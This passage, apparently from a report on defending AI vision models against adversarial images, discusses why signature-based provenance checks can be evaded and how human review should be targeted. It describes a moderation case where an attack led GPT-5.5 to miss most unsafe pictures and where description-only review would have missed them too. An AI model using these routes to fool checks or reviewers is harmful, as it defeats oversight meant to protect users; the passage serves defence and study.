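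An attacker can get around a signature check by altering the scene instead of the file, because a camera will still produce a valid signature for a photograph of a misleading poster or an altered cone. Ordinary resizing and compression also break a simple signature, so a service has to decide what to do with the many harmless pictures without a valid one. Provenance checks are therefore most practical where one organisation controls the whole path from camera to model, such as in a factory or a hospital, and least practical for pictures that the public uploads.

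Human reviewers can catch small perturbations, because these attacks are meant to leave the correct answer clear to a person. The difficulty is choosing which pictures to review. If a service receives a million pictures a day and 100 of them are adversarial, reviewing a random 1% means looking at 10,000 pictures to find about one attack. It makes more sense to select cases where a mistake would be serious, such as a large insurance payment or a medical decision, and to review them regardless of the model's confidence score.

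In content moderation, human review can fail if it happens at the wrong stage. After O-Attack, GPT-5.5 missed most of the unsafe pictures, so reviewers who saw only the pictures it flagged would not have seen the ones it missed. Reviewers who read only the model's description of a harmless scene would have had no reason to object, though they could have seen the violence immediately by opening the picture.
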